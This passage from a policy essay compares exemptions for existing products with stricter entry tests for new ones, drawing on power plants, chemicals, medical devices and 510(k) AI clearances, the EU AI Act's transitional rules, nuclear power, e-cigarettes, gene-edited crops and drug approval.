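For cars, the estimated increase in emissions was small and brief. Stavins reports that Gruenspecht used data on sales and scrapping, along with an estimate of how much the 1981 American emission standards added to the price of a new car. Gruenspecht calculated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5% over their first five years. Because people kept their old cars longer, carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three were lower than they would have been without them. By 1990 the reduction was 4.5% for carbon monoxide and 15% for hydrocarbons.

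Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, and found that this would produce cleaner air than either the standards as written or no standards. A government can therefore offset much of the effect by paying owners to scrap the old product, even if it does not want to impose a new rule on them.

Researchers disagree more about power plants. Stavins describes two studies that found stricter air rules kept old plants running. Maloney and Brady (1988) concluded that the delay in replacing them had made the air dirtier. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), using different data for 1969 to 1983, found that regulation had raised the average age of plants by more than 22%, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. One possible reason is that coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so new plants may not have been much cleaner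 than the ones they would have replaced.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, offers another explanation. He built a model in which a boiler's owner decides each year whether to keep or replace it, what kind to buy, and whether to add a scrubber or burn cleaner coal. He fitted the model to about 1,800 American boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. When he simulated 10% stricter standards for new boilers, with the exemption kept, owners replaced fewer boilers, as Gruenspecht's theory predicts. But emissions were 10% lower after ten years, because almost all the boilers that owners no longer built would have burned coal, which emits far more sulphur dioxide than oil or gas.

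Ending the exemption had a much larger effect in Heutel's simulation. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt from the federal standards, and if Congress had ended the exemption that year, emissions in 1995 would have been about 60% lower. This figure depends heavily on how the model represents the law. Heutel treated the standards as a tax on sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel, because they limit the rate of emissions. When he taxed total emissions instead, owners could save money by running old boilers less, and ending the exemption reduced emissions by only about 5%. He considers the first version closer to the law, but the 60% is hard to rely on when the two results differ so much.

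Bialek and colleagues measured the exemption from New Source Review more directly, by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones and adjusting for age, size, state rules and other differences. On average, an exempt boiler ran for 787 more hours a year. It was also 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year, which cut the average chance of retirement by 84%. They estimate that without the exemption, the boilers in their study would have emitted 1.6 million short tons less sulphur dioxide in 1998, nearly a third less than the 5.2 million they did emit. They put the damage from the extra emissions at $65 billion for that year, in 2000 dollars.

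They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They assumed that coal plants would have generated the same amount of electricity without the exemption. Higher costs would probably have shifted some generation to other fuels, so the true saving may have been larger. They also found that the exemption mattered less in states with strict sulphur rules of their own.

Evidence from outside American electricity generation is more limited. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, an OECD working paper, covers coal plants in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. Bialek and colleagues report that it found plants retired significantly later where the gap between the rules for old and new plants was larger. But they also cite Levinson's (1999) study of American printing and paint factories, which found no significant link between exemptions and factory age. Even within the power industry,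 *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that stricter enforcement of the modification rule led owners to invest less in vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions.

Most of the power plant studies find that exemptions keep old equipment in use. They also give good reason to think the air would have been cleaner if old and new plants had faced the same rule. There is much less evidence that a strict rule for new plants leaves the air dirtier than no rule at all, and in the clearest case, American cars in the 1980s, the effect lasted only a few years.

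### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to list the chemicals already in commercial use in the United States. About 62,000 went on the first list, and manufacturers could keep selling them without a safety review. Anyone who wanted to make an unlisted chemical had to notify the agency 90 days in advance. The agency could then restrict the chemical or ask for more information, but the maker did not have to run a standard set of safety tests first.

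No agency could have reviewed 62,000 chemicals at once, and Congress was unwilling to halt their sale in the meantime. It let the EPA restrict them later, but only if the agency showed that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", taking its benefits into account, and chose the least burdensome way to reduce that risk. To order a company to test a chemical, the agency generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. For many old chemicals, it had too little information to meet this requirement.

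The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard the terms were to meet. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome measures. After that the agency made little use of its power over old chemicals, and by 2016 it had restricted only a handful.

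Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must also work through the old chemicals in order of priority, evaluating at least 20 high-priority ones at a time and normally finishing each within three years. The agency must rule on a new chemical's safety before a company can start manufacturing it. Previously, the company could go ahead if the agency did not respond.

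The reform made the old chemicals subject to review, but they remain on sale in the meantime. At a rate of 20 every three years, the EPA would need 9,300 years to evaluate 62,000 chemicals. The number it actually has to evaluate is much smaller, because many are no longer produced and the agency can set low-priority ones aside. Even so, most existing chemicals will stay in use for many years before the agency evaluates them under the new law. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos.

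### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

Congress began requiring safety reviews for medical devices in the same year, 1976, after a contraceptive implant called the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women. The new law required premarket approval for the riskiest devices, which usually means the manufacturer must submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Devices already on the market could stay there, and even the high-risk ones needed no approval until the FDA called for applications.

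On its own, this exemption would have been unfair to new competitors. If one company could go on selling its 1975 hip implant without a trial, a rival with a nearly identical implant would still have had to pay for a trial. Congress therefore let the rival share the exemption. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which regulators call its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have either the same technology, or different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no new kind of safety question.

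In a 1996 case, the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on an application for premarket approval. The Court also pointed out that the shorter review was concerned with equivalence, not safety. A dangerous new device could therefore pass if its predicate was equally dangerous.

The FDA can clear a device because it resembles an earlier one, and the new device can then serve as the predicate for a third, so small differences can build up. Suppose each new model fails 5% more often than the one before it, a difference too small for ordinary testing to detect. After 20 steps, the latest model will fail about 2.7 times as often as the original. The same could happen with AI models if developers judged each one only against its predecessor.

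Metal-on-metal hip implants show what can go wrong. In most artificial hips, a ball attached to the thigh bone turns in a plastic-lined socket, but in these implants both surfaces are metal. Surgeons implanted early versions in the 1960s but had largely given them up by the mid-1970s because too many failed. Those versions could still serve as predicates, because a device qualified if it had been on the market before the 1976 law, even if it had performed badly.

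One of their descendants was the ASR XL, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) without requiring a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates back more than fifty years through 95 devices. The implant combined features from different predicates, and no one had tested the combination in patients before it went on sale. As the metal surfaces wore, they could release particles that inflamed and destroyed the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR implants in 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients with the XL version had needed another operation within five years. By then about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant.

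An exemption for old products usually puts new ones at a disadvantage, but it helped the ASR XL, which avoided a stricter test because it resembled older hip implants that had never undergone it. A two-year trial of a few hundred people might still have missed the problem, because many of the failures came years after surgery. Records covering thousands of patients over a much longer period revealed it.

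In 1990, Congress told the FDA to either call for approval applications for the remaining high-risk devices from before 1976 or move them to a lower risk class. The FDA did not end the exemption for metal-on-metal total hip replacements until 2016, when it required premarket approval for them.

Most medical AI now also enters the American market through 510(k). At the end of 2024 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,000 entries, and about 97% had come through this route. Many are programs that mark possible abnormalities on a scan for a radiologist to check. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of AI-enabled devices and found that more than a third of the devices descended from ones that did not use AI. In radiology, the task the AI performed often changed from one device to the next.

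Most moderate-risk medical devices go through 510(k), and the FDA can ask for data on how accurately a program performs, so the high share does not prove that these devices are unsafe. But similarity to an earlier device is harder to judge for software than for a hip implant. Two programs that read the same scans for the same purpose can make different mistakes because their developers trained them on data from different patients. A clearance is therefore much better evidence of safety if it rests on tests of the new program than if it relies on the predicate's record.

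### Systems already on the market under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The requirements include standards for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

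The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. But the later dates enlarge the exemption in Article 111, because systems that reach the market before the requirements apply do not have to meet them. The table combines the amended dates with the rest of Article 111, from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

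| What is already on the market | Cut-off date | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As above | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
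| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark their output |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The AI Act's bans on particular practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, apply to old and new systems alike. A medical device exempt from the Act's requirements must still comply with EU medical device law.

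The article contains both kinds of partial exemption that Bruce Huber describes. Providers of general-purpose models and systems for public authorities face a deadline, while providers of other high-risk systems can keep their exemption indefinitely if they avoid the trigger. Deadlines are harder to avoid, but they still need enforcement. Owners of old underground fuel tanks in the United States had until December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and Huber cites a later official estimate that more than a quarter of tanks did not comply with the rules.

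The 2026 amendment also specifies that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so one lawful sale before the cut-off protects every later copy of the same design. Suppose a company sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027. It could sell 1,000 more copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launched a similar program in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The American exemption for power plants was narrower, since a new boiler had to meet the new standards even if it was identical to an old one.

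It is less clear which changes would end the exemption. The European Union explains that copies stay exempt "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but that a "significant change" triggers full compliance. It does not say what happens after a small change. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had this assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with. A program that switches from ranking job applicants to ranking patients has clearly changed its purpose, but it is harder to say whether replacing the underlying AI model is a substantial modification if the purpose stays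 the same.

Software providers could therefore face the same choice as the owners of old power plants. A company that discovers that its exempt hiring program treats some applicants unfairly may hesitate to redesign it, because a large enough change would make the program subject to the full requirements. But most software changes much more often than a boiler, so many systems may lose the exemption within a few years. Stavins's analysis suggests that such an exemption does more harm the longer old products stay in use and the faster new ones improve. AI systems usually have short lives but improve quickly, so the harm from this exemption is hard to predict.

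## How have stricter tests for newcomers shaped past approvals?

A strict entry test can keep out a product that would have replaced a more dangerous one, so people keep dying from the old hazard. Critics often cite nuclear power, e-cigarettes and gene-edited crops. Defenders cite thalidomide, a drug that an American regulator kept off the market, and leaded petrol and asbestos, which no regulator stopped in time.

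### Nuclear power and coal

Coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *Electricity generation and health* that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the yearly electricity use of 150,000 people in the EU. For nuclear power they estimated about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, including accidents at work, or about one death every 14 years to supply the same number of people.

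Adding the projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, does not change the ranking. In 2006 the World Health Organization estimated up to 9,000 such deaths in the three most affected countries. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so those deaths would add about 0.09 per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about 150 times as deadly as nuclear power.

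However, the gap depends on the coal plant. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributed more than 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to coal plants between 1999 and 2007, but only 1,600 in 2020. That works out at about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and 2 in 2020, after owners had fitted scrubbers or closed their dirtiest plants. Keeping out a reactor therefore led to many more deaths when the alternative was an old plant with no scrubber.

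Such plants were exempt from the strictest federal air rules, while the rules for reactors kept tightening. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. In 1971 a court required full environmental reviews. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demanded design changes even to half-built reactors. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favoured nuclear power, reported that during the 1970s the steel needed for a plant of a given output rose by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, which never entered commercial service because local governments refused to help plan an evacuation.

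American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled about half of them. They finished none of those they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Regulation was one reason, but demand for electricity also grew much more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Utilities had already cancelled about 40 reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Regulation does not explain all of the rise in nuclear construction costs either. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. The effects of regulation and soft costs are hard to separate, because some supervisors were there to document compliance with the rules, and a design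 change halfway through construction leaves workers idle. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which also licensed its reactors but built the same designs repeatedly.

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show how much can go wrong after approval. The NRC licensed them in 2012, and the second began commercial operation in 2024. Together they cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, partly because construction began before the detailed design was complete. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider how it models the harm from low doses of radiation, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Faster decisions would help developers who pay interest while they wait, but they would not have prevented most of the 12-year delay between Vogtle's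 licence and its completion.

The best estimates of how many people die when a country gives up nuclear power come from closures of existing reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately shut down almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

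A 2019 draft of the study by Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year, which is higher than the published figure. The draft's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, is well known, but it may also be too high. It was calculated from pollution levels, and nobody can identify the people who died.

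Japan's shutdowns did harm in a different way. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that these deaths numbered about 1,280 in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014 and exceeded those from the accident itself. The abstract of the published version leaves out that comparison. Help with heating bills might have prevented some of these deaths even with the reactors closed.

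Both studies measure the effects of replacing existing reactors with fossil fuels. They do not measure the effect of licensing, since the German and Japanese reactors had all been licensed already. Using them to produce an estimate for the United States would require knowing how many more reactors utilities would have built under looser rules and how safely they would have run.

### E-cigarettes and cigarettes

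American tobacco law is an unusually clear case of stricter rules for newcomers. Under a 2009 law, products on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market, which protected most of the cigarettes then on sale. A company with a later product generally has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that the FDA must weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that people who use no tobacco will start. Conventional cigarettes would almost certainly fail that test, since smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year.

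E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and limited testing has found far lower levels of toxins in them than in cigarettes. Nobody has followed users for long enough to measure how many will die from using them. Researchers who model the effects often assume that e-cigarettes carry 5% of the risk of smoking, a figure that originated in the judgement of a small expert panel, and test how the results change at 40%. The evidence that e-cigarettes help smokers quit is much firmer. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, is confident, based on studies up to January 2026, that they help more people quit than nicotine replacement therapy does.

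The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016 and eventually set a September 2020 application deadline for products already on sale. FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* shows that by September 2024 it had authorised 34 e-cigarette products and issued about 1.3 million denials. It had also turned away millions of other applications before reviewing the science. These counts exaggerate how selective the agency was, because each flavour and strength can count as a separate product and one company applied for more than 17 million. Most applicants still failed, and until May 2026 the FDA authorised only tobacco and menthol flavours.

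The FDA wanted strong evidence that sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes helped adults quit or cut down on smoking more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. It was therefore comparing them with other e-cigarettes rather than with cigarettes. A mango e-cigarette that helped smokers quit as well as a tobacco-flavoured one would probably be far safer than smoking, but it would still fail. This comparison makes sense if smokers can already buy the tobacco-flavoured one, because the mango version then adds only its appeal to teenagers, but it makes less sense if some smokers will switch only to mango.

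Companies that the FDA had turned down complained that it had changed its requirements after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that argument, but it did not decide whether the agency should have consulted the public before adopting the comparison between flavours. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that it should have. The court set aside several denials on that ground, without finding that the products were safe. The same month, the Ninth Circuit upheld the FDA's approach, according to *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026) from Mealey's.

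By then the FDA had opened a second route to authorisation. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas, bringing the total to 45 products. Buyers have to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working if the two are separated. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely, but that the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than a tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that the fruit flavours did not have to do better, because young people were unlikely to use them. The total has since grown, as CBS News reported in August in *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*.

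Most e-cigarettes sold in American shops have not passed the test, according to *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*. Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) matched checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops with the FDA's list of authorised products, and estimated that unauthorised ones made up 69.4% of sales by value. Every e-cigarette sold in a flavour other than tobacco or menthol was unauthorised. The FDA said in *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) that it lacked the resources to pursue every such product, and that it would generally give low priority to those whose applications had reached scientific review. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have sued over this policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.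 Subsidiaries of two large tobacco companies complain instead that the FDA takes years longer than the law allows to review applications while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

The worry about young users was well founded. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* reports that 20% of middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2019. By 2025, 5.2% used e-cigarettes and 1.4% smoked cigarettes, according to FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. Enforcement increased during the decline, but sweet flavours were still widely sold illegally, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the entry test.

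There is no reliable estimate of how many people have died because the FDA refused e-cigarettes. The closest figures come from earlier modelling cited by Lee, Fry and colleagues (2021) in *Estimating the reduction in US mortality if cigarettes were largely replaced*. In that modelling, e-cigarettes replaced most cigarettes and prevented between 1.6 million and 6.6 million American deaths from 2016 to 2100, or roughly 19,000 to 78,000 a year. These figures don't measure the effect of the FDA's refusals, because approving more products would not by itself make most smokers switch, and those who want a sweet flavour can usually find one now.

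Similar modelling for Germany suggests that the number of deaths vaping prevents depends less on its exact risk than on whether people who vape would otherwise have smoked. *The smoking and vaping model* projected that vaping would prevent almost 300,000 deaths by 2060 if it carried 5% of the risk of smoking, and still 200,000 if it carried 40%.

Some American states have restricted flavoured e-cigarettes, which allows a more direct test of that question. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* compared 18- to 29-year-olds in states with and without these restrictions. For every five fewer daily vapers, it found 3.1 to 4.4 more daily smokers. If the restrictions caused that change, they probably did more harm than good in this age group, even if vaping carries 40% of the risk of smoking. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths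 and Adults* also linked restrictions to more smoking among young people, except for the youngest group in 2023. The reasons for this link were unclear. Smoking was already low in these states, so it may have had less room to fall.

Wansley thought the FDA had acted too late rather than too strictly, and proposed letting regulators temporarily restrict a new product while they ran randomised experiments, for example on whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit. Under this approach, the FDA would have had better evidence before a fifth of students were vaping.

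### Gene-edited crops and older ways of making mutants

Since the first half of the twentieth century, plant breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations throughout the DNA, then kept any plants with useful traits. They have registered more than 3,000 varieties made this way. Gene editing lets a breeder change a chosen place in the DNA, although unintended changes can still occur.

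The European Union's law on genetically modified organisms, passed in 2001, requires a risk assessment and authorisation before anyone can plant or sell a modified crop. It exempts older methods of causing mutations because people had used them for a long time without apparent harm. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods, including gene editing. A wheat plant with a particular mutation therefore had to go through the full procedure if a breeder produced the mutation by gene editing, but not if the breeder used radiation.

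No one can compare these crops by deaths per year, because researchers have not linked any deaths to either method. Batista and colleagues (2008) compared rice altered by radiation, the exempt method, with rice that had received a foreign gene, and found that radiation had often changed the activity of more genes. This is weak evidence about safety, since most such changes are harmless. Ordinary breeding has produced hazards. Breeders withdrew the Lenape potato around 1970, a few years after its release, because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

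The legal distinction therefore rests on experience with the methods, not on a measured difference in harm. Experience has some value, particularly if regulators do not yet know what kinds of errors a new method causes. But a long record for radiation breeding as a whole offers little assurance about the next variety, whose mutations will be new.

European farmers grow no gene-edited crops commercially, while Japanese shoppers have been able to buy a gene-edited tomato since 2021. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a reform that would exempt edited plants from most of the 2001 law if the changes are few and conventional breeding could have produced them. Plants that don't meet these conditions, and any plants edited to tolerate herbicides, would still need authorisation. Regulators would look more at the plant and less at the method used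 to make it.

Most estimates of lives lost in this field concern Golden Rice, which contains added genes that let it produce a source of vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in about a decade because it did not grow the rice. The estimate holds only if the rice was ready, farmers would have grown it and poor families would have eaten it. It also does not cover gene editing or European law. There is evidence that gene-edited crops have been delayed in Europe, but there is no sound estimate of any resulting deaths.

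### Thalidomide, leaded petrol and asbestos

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. West Germany did not require proof of safety before a drug went on sale. By the time Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, it had injured thousands of unborn children in West Germany and more than 10,000 worldwide. Many were born with severely shortened arms or legs, and many died soon after birth.

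An American company applied to the FDA in September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, the drug could have gone on sale after 60 days if the agency had not objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept sending the application back because the evidence of safety was poor, and later because of reports that the drug damaged nerves. The FDA counted 17 births affected by the drug in the United States, several of them to mothers who had received trial samples. West Germany, with a quarter as many births overall as the United States, had about 5,000 cases. At the same rate, the United States would have had around 20,000, though it might have had fewer because American sales would have started later.

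Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused it. The burden of proof protected Americans by delaying the drug until doctors elsewhere discovered the harm. That protection depended partly on patients in other countries, whose use of the drug had served as an unplanned trial.

Leaded petrol did not face a stricter test when it was new. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the additive. Companies suspended sales while a federal committee examined 252 men who had worked with cars or petrol. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that harm might appear over a longer time and asked for further studies. The industry paid for most of the research that followed, and sales continued for decades.

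A rule that made companies prove leaded petrol was safe would probably have kept it off the market. Scientists had long known that lead was poisonous, several warned against the fuel in 1925, and refiners had other ways to reduce knocking. Leaded petrol was still sold for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop. Tsai and Hatfield (2011) estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year. They extrapolated across countries, so the figure could be far off, but even a tenth of it would outweigh anything plausibly lost by delaying the fuel's introduction.

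Asbestos would have been harder to catch. It was already in wide use when British inspectors examined 363 asbestos textile workers and reported in 1930 that about a quarter had scarred lungs. Some of the cancers it causes appear 30 or 40 years after exposure, so a trial lasting two or three years could have missed them. Britain did not ban the last type until 1999, and asbestos still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. The failure was mainly slow action against a product already in use after the evidence had arrived. That is a stronger reason for long-term monitoring and the power to withdraw a product than for a stricter test at the start.

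### The cost of stricter drug approval

Thalidomide led Congress to tighten American drug law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and the FDA had to approve it before it could go on sale. The older law had been enough to stop thalidomide, so the case supports requiring proof of safety more clearly than the new requirement to prove effectiveness.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what that demand had cost. American companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used a model based on the earlier period to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. He also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He estimated the overall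 loss to consumers in money rather than lives, and concluded that it was equal to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

His critics doubted that the law had caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries without the same law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, regulation roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

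Peltzman also counts the loss of a useless drug much like the loss of a good one, unless sales show the difference. They may not, because patients often cannot tell whether a medicine worked. When the FDA reviewed older drugs under the new standard, it found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products were ineffective, though many had sold for years.

Both sides of this dispute have used the heart drug practolol as evidence. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. Trials found that it reduced deaths after heart attacks. But in Britain, where doctors could prescribe it from 1970, it damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and the company withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Practolol may still have done more good than harm. However, American patients could have received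 one of the related drugs that prevented heart deaths without this side effect, so the harm done by refusing practolol depends on how quickly the FDA approved the others.

### How much the cases can prove

These histories show that regulators make both kinds of error and that either can kill thousands of people, but they cannot show which is more common. Writers remember thalidomide because the drug was a disaster, and nuclear power because the alternative was so deadly. Few people write about a sedative that the FDA delayed for a year and that proved no better or worse than those already on sale. Adding more famous cases would not fix this, because they are not a random sample.

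Strict tests for nuclear power may also have produced the safety record that critics cite against them. Nuclear power's low death rate comes mostly from reactors that regulators required to have containment buildings and backup cooling. The Chernobyl reactor, built under a much weaker regulatory system, had no full containment. Looser rules might have led to a higher death rate, so it would be a mistake to count every unbuilt reactor as a loss.

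A better study would start with every product submitted for approval, or at least every one affected by a change in the rules. Philipson and colleagues (2008) came closer to this by studying a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000 at the extreme upper limit. On those figures, the slower reviews before 1992 did more harm than good. But the law mainly sped up reviews of the same evidence, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if regulators asked for less proof.

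## Do costs and uncertainty justify stricter rules for new technologies?

We cannot tell from history which kind of error regulators make more often, so people who defend stricter rules for new technologies also rely on general arguments. Two are about costs. Safety is cheaper to design in than to add later, and old equipment will wear out anyway. The other two are about uncertainty. Waiting may reveal a harm before it becomes permanent, and one flaw in an AI model can affect every copy at once. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and several of those conditions are not met when a machine replaces a person.

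### Designing safety in or adding it later

Shavell imagines a factory that installed a good smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. The old one still works, so the factory would pay full price for the new one and reduce pollution only slightly further. A new factory has no scrubber, so it would get the full reduction in pollution for the same price.

His figures are for an unnamed safety device, but they also work for a scrubber. Suppose the old scrubber leaves a 7% chance of $700,000 in harm, and a new one that costs $20,000 would reduce that chance to 5%.

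- Keeping the old scrubber: 7% × $700,000 = $49,000
- Replacing it: $20,000 + 5% × $700,000 = $55,000

The old factory should keep its scrubber, because a new one would cost $20,000 and prevent only $14,000 of expected harm. If a new factory without a scrubber had a 10% chance of causing the same harm, its expected cost would be $70,000. Buying the new scrubber would reduce the total to $55,000, including the scrubber's price. A regulator who wants to keep total costs low should therefore require the new scrubber only in the new factory, and accept a 7% risk from the old factory but no more than 5% from the new one.

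Small changes to the example can reverse the answer for the old factory:

| Situation | Net cost of replacing | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $20,000 | $14,000 | Keep |
| The old scrubber needs $9,000 of maintenance | $11,000 | $14,000 | Replace |
| The owner can sell the old scrubber for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Replace |
| The harm is $900,000, and $22,000 buys a scrubber that leaves a 4% risk | $22,000 | $27,000 | Replace |
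| The same, but refitting the factory costs $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Keep |
| The same, but refitting costs $1,000 during a renovation | $23,000 | $27,000 | Replace |

The argument is also much weaker if the old factory never had a scrubber. With the 10% figure, a new scrubber would prevent $35,000 of expected harm for $20,000, so only a high refitting cost could justify an exemption. Many of the power plants that Congress exempted had no scrubber.

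Shavell accepts some exemption for power plants but criticises one that can last forever, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. He would limit how long the exemption lasts or require evidence that it was still worthwhile. He is more comfortable with the rule that lets a house stay 30 feet from the road after the legal minimum rises to 50, because moving the house would cost tens of thousands of dollars and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic.

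This argument applies only to lasting precautions. People choose anew each time how carefully to drive or how often to check a tank for leaks, so their past efforts are no reason to hold them to a lower standard now. Shavell's reasoning therefore does little to justify a lower standard for human driving. However, engineers can give every car of a new model faster reactions before it leaves the factory, but nobody can retrofit a human driver. That is a good reason to ask for whatever extra safety designers can add cheaply, but not to keep a car that is already safer than human drivers off the road until they have added it.

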